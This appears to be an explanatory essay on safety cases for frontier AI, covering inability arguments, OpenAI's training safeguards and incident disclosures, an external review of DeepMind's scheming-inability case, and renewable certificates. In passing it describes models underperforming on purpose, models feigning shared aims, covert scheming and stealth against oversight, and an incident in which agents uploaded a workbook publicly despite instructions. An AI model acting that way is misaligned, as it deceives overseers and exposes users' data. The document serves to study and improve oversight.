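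Inability arguments suit unlisted uses best, because if a model can't carry out a month of skilled laboratory planning, no user can get it to do so, whatever the request. But inability is hard to establish. Although a success in a test proves that the model has an ability, a failure may mean only that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools, and users of an open-ended system will try combinations that the testers didn't. A model may also do badly on purpose.

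Inability arguments also expire. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 160 hours. METR puts the longest time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend applied to this project, a model would reach 160 hours after

3.6 × log₂(160/27) ≈ 9 months.

By then the model would succeed half the time, so a developer worried about even a 5% chance of success would have to stop relying on the argument much earlier.

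OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

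Bloomfield and Rushby place safety arguments on a spectrum according to how much they depend on trusting the AI component. They would rather guard the component than trust it. A safeguard that limits access can cover unlisted uses, as the charity's separate computer does. One that has to recognise harmful behaviour is less reliable with an open-ended system, because the safeguard's designers must have some idea of what the harm will look like.

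A good disposition would, in principle, cover every use, because a model that reliably avoided harming people would also avoid it in new situations. But developers can observe a disposition only in particular situations, and it may not carry over to others. Opus 5, for example, behaved unevenly in the reruns of the break-ins.

### Starting the case before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering at the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design, revise it until they retire the system, and change what they build as they learn about hazards. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, on the grounds that testers couldn't make it do anything dangerous. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they don't treat the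 absence of crashes in testing as enough to show that a plane is safe.

Developers have more choices before they train a model, when they could ask whether a design's extra performance is worth hiding the model's reasoning. After training, they can add safeguards or withhold the model, but they have already paid for it and may have customers waiting.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the choice of hazards. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework influenced much of the later work, considered only catastrophes that caused billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal would become a hazard only once its effects reached that size. An engineer would normally record the bad goal as a hazard first, then assess how likely and severe its effects are.

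The criticised work already contains some replies, which Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on decisions about release, and wrote that others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss maintaining a case throughout a system's life, and a later paper by Hilton and colleagues mentions steps during development. Feakins and colleagues consider all of this insufficient.

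AI developers can also reply that they have less control over their product than aircraft designers do. An engineer can choose how strong a wing will be, but a developer often has to test a model to find out what it can do. Some of the evidence therefore has to wait until the model is built. This is a good reason to test finished models, but it doesn't justify waiting until then to think about hazards.

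Starting earlier wouldn't complete the list of hazards either. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, whose main claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It examines two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They offer it only as an illustration and accept that nobody is yet sure which hazards such a case should include.

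The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects more fundamentally that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, because some cases merely confirm a decision already made, which engineers call "paper safety". But they answer that a properly written case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start.

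### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind has published one of the most explicit safety cases for a frontier model. It concerns covert scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is an inability argument with two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

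If both statements are true, the model can't cause severe harm in this way. A great advantage of this argument is that nobody has to establish the model's aims.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, under which a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

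Many of their most important findings concern the safety case's unclear purpose and scope. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case doesn't define "severe harm", so they had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They didn't know whether the "model" included memory, tools and other software. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Gmail. They also couldn't tell whether it covered honest mistakes by the model, or people misusing a scheming model.

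An evaluator can't repair such gaps with better tests, because each reading of the claim needs different evidence.

The reviewers also challenged the first step, which DeepMind had supported by asserting that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty software release lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. These events show that ordinary oversight sometimes lets through a single, very damaging change, even without stealth. However, both were accidents, and the Knight loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same.

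For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks strong stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Their findings on situational awareness were the same. DeepMind had recorded several defeaters itself but still expected the case to hold in the near future, and it did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable.

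DeepMind's own work was also likely to make the safety case out of date. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to develop both. The reviewers recommend specifying in such a case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and judged its safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the company meant the case as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field. They would have had more trouble finding faults in the argument if it had been less explicit.

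### Certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues argue that the safety of an open-ended system depends on time. They use the research sense of the term, in which a system keeps producing outputs that are both novel and learnable. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that an output *A* does, and let *M*ₜ be what an observer has learned by time *t*. The observer's estimate of the risk from an output at a later time *t*′ is

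*R*ₜ(*A*ₜ′) = E[*h*(*A*ₜ′) | *M*ₜ],

the average harm the observer expects, given everything seen so far. The output is acceptably safe if this is no more than a limit *ε*. A certificate fails if there are times *t* < *t*′ < *t*\* such that

*R*ₜ(*A*ₜ′) ≤ *ε* and *R*ₜ(*A*ₜ\*) > *ε*.

In words, the output at *t*′ looks safe enough from what the observer knows at time *t*, but a later one does not. The inspector could therefore have foreseen the problem and issued a certificate that ended before *t*\*. A more worrying case is a later output that also looks safe at time *t* but turns out to be dangerous. An inspector can catch that only by continuing to watch.

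Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. They derive this from novelty, which means that a system's outputs become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning at time *t*. But learnability implies that an observer who keeps learning will find the outputs easier to predict over time.

A very simple system can be both novel and learnable. Suppose it produces one number a day, starting from 0, and each number is one higher or one lower than the last, at random. The best forecast for any later day is the current number, and the average squared error of that forecast equals the number of days ahead. The system is novel because the error grows without limit once an observer stops watching. It is also learnable, since an observer who keeps watching can forecast any particular day with less error as that day approaches.

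Now suppose that numbers above 10 or below −10 are harmful. Nobody can predict the number on day 100, but an inspector can safely certify the system for the first ten days, because it can't pass 10 or −10 in that time. If the number is 4 on day ten, the inspector can renew the certificate for six days. If it reaches 10 or −10, the inspector must stop the system. The system never produces a harmful number while certified, even though it is as unpredictable as the definition requires.

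The inspector succeeds because the steps are small and somebody can stop the system in time. If the steps grew larger every day, the system could still be novel and learnable, but the inspector would have to renew the certificate more and more often and might eventually be too late. Even when a system is learnable, forecasts may never become good enough, or may improve only after harm occurs. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last, which would keep the steps small, and they call for continuous safety evaluation. These proposals make sense only if an observer can learn something useful by continuing to watch, so their argument supports renewable certificates better than it supports intrinsic unpredictability.

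### Keeping a case up to date

The charity would have to review its case whenever something important changed, for example if it gave the agent a new tool, noticed an unfamiliar kind of request, or read about an accident at another charity. It would also have to review the case if the model's supplier updated it, because the 600 pages would then be evidence about a model the charity no longer used. Lee and colleagues warn that such updates can happen without notice.

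OpenAI now wants developers to make such arguments during training, which partly answers the York criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

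According to the journalist 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone outside the group that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report that looks for its weaknesses, and the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

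The dissenting report is in effect a search for defeaters, and the automatic pause is a stop condition. Stop conditions are especially useful for hazards that nobody has listed, because whatever causes an alert, the run stops if nobody answers it, but something still has to trigger the alert.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier models are now trained without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. The company can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is fast enough to limit damage that builds up over hours, but an agent can delete a database in less time.

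Incidents are another source of defeaters. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. Any safety case that relied on agents following that instruction would need revising. The article also reports that any OpenAI employee can now flag suspected misbehaviour. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, while complex cases involving other organisations take longer. Employees who want an incident made public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

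OpenAI has also tested improved monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which an internal model had misbehaved. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the company has dealt with known problems, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

Some of OpenAI's commitments follow from laws in California and the European Union. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its released models and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to considering at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other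 software increase the risk. The second rule matters more because, at the pace METR has measured, the length of task the best models can complete more than triples in six months.

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round will stay below the danger level too. The result therefore holds only until the next round, and only if the alert threshold is far enough below the danger level. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Developers can change these policies, so anyone relying on a halting condition should check that it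 is still in force.

### Does anyone understand the case?

Someone can approve an up-to-date safety case without understanding it. Barrett and Bloomfield, who worked on the DeepMind review, think this risk is growing because developers are in a hurry and language models can now write safety documents that look coherent. They and their colleagues propose that others should be able to assess the approver's understanding as an explicit part of the decision (2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*).

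Under this proposal, the decision-maker signs a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing it that way. For each, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also records what they don't understand and whether that matters.

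Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants a coding agent to write some of the software for its robots, which work alongside people. Working through the method led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish someone who understands the case from someone who has memorised it. They also found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers don't currently provide.

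With an open-ended agent, prediction is probably the most revealing of the five abilities to test. An examiner could describe a task that appears nowhere in the safety case, ask the director what the agent will do, and then run the agent on that task in a closed environment. A few correct answers wouldn't prove much, but a director who was confidently wrong would have a good reason to delay approval. A director who admitted not knowing could still approve the agent for work where a surprise would do little damage.
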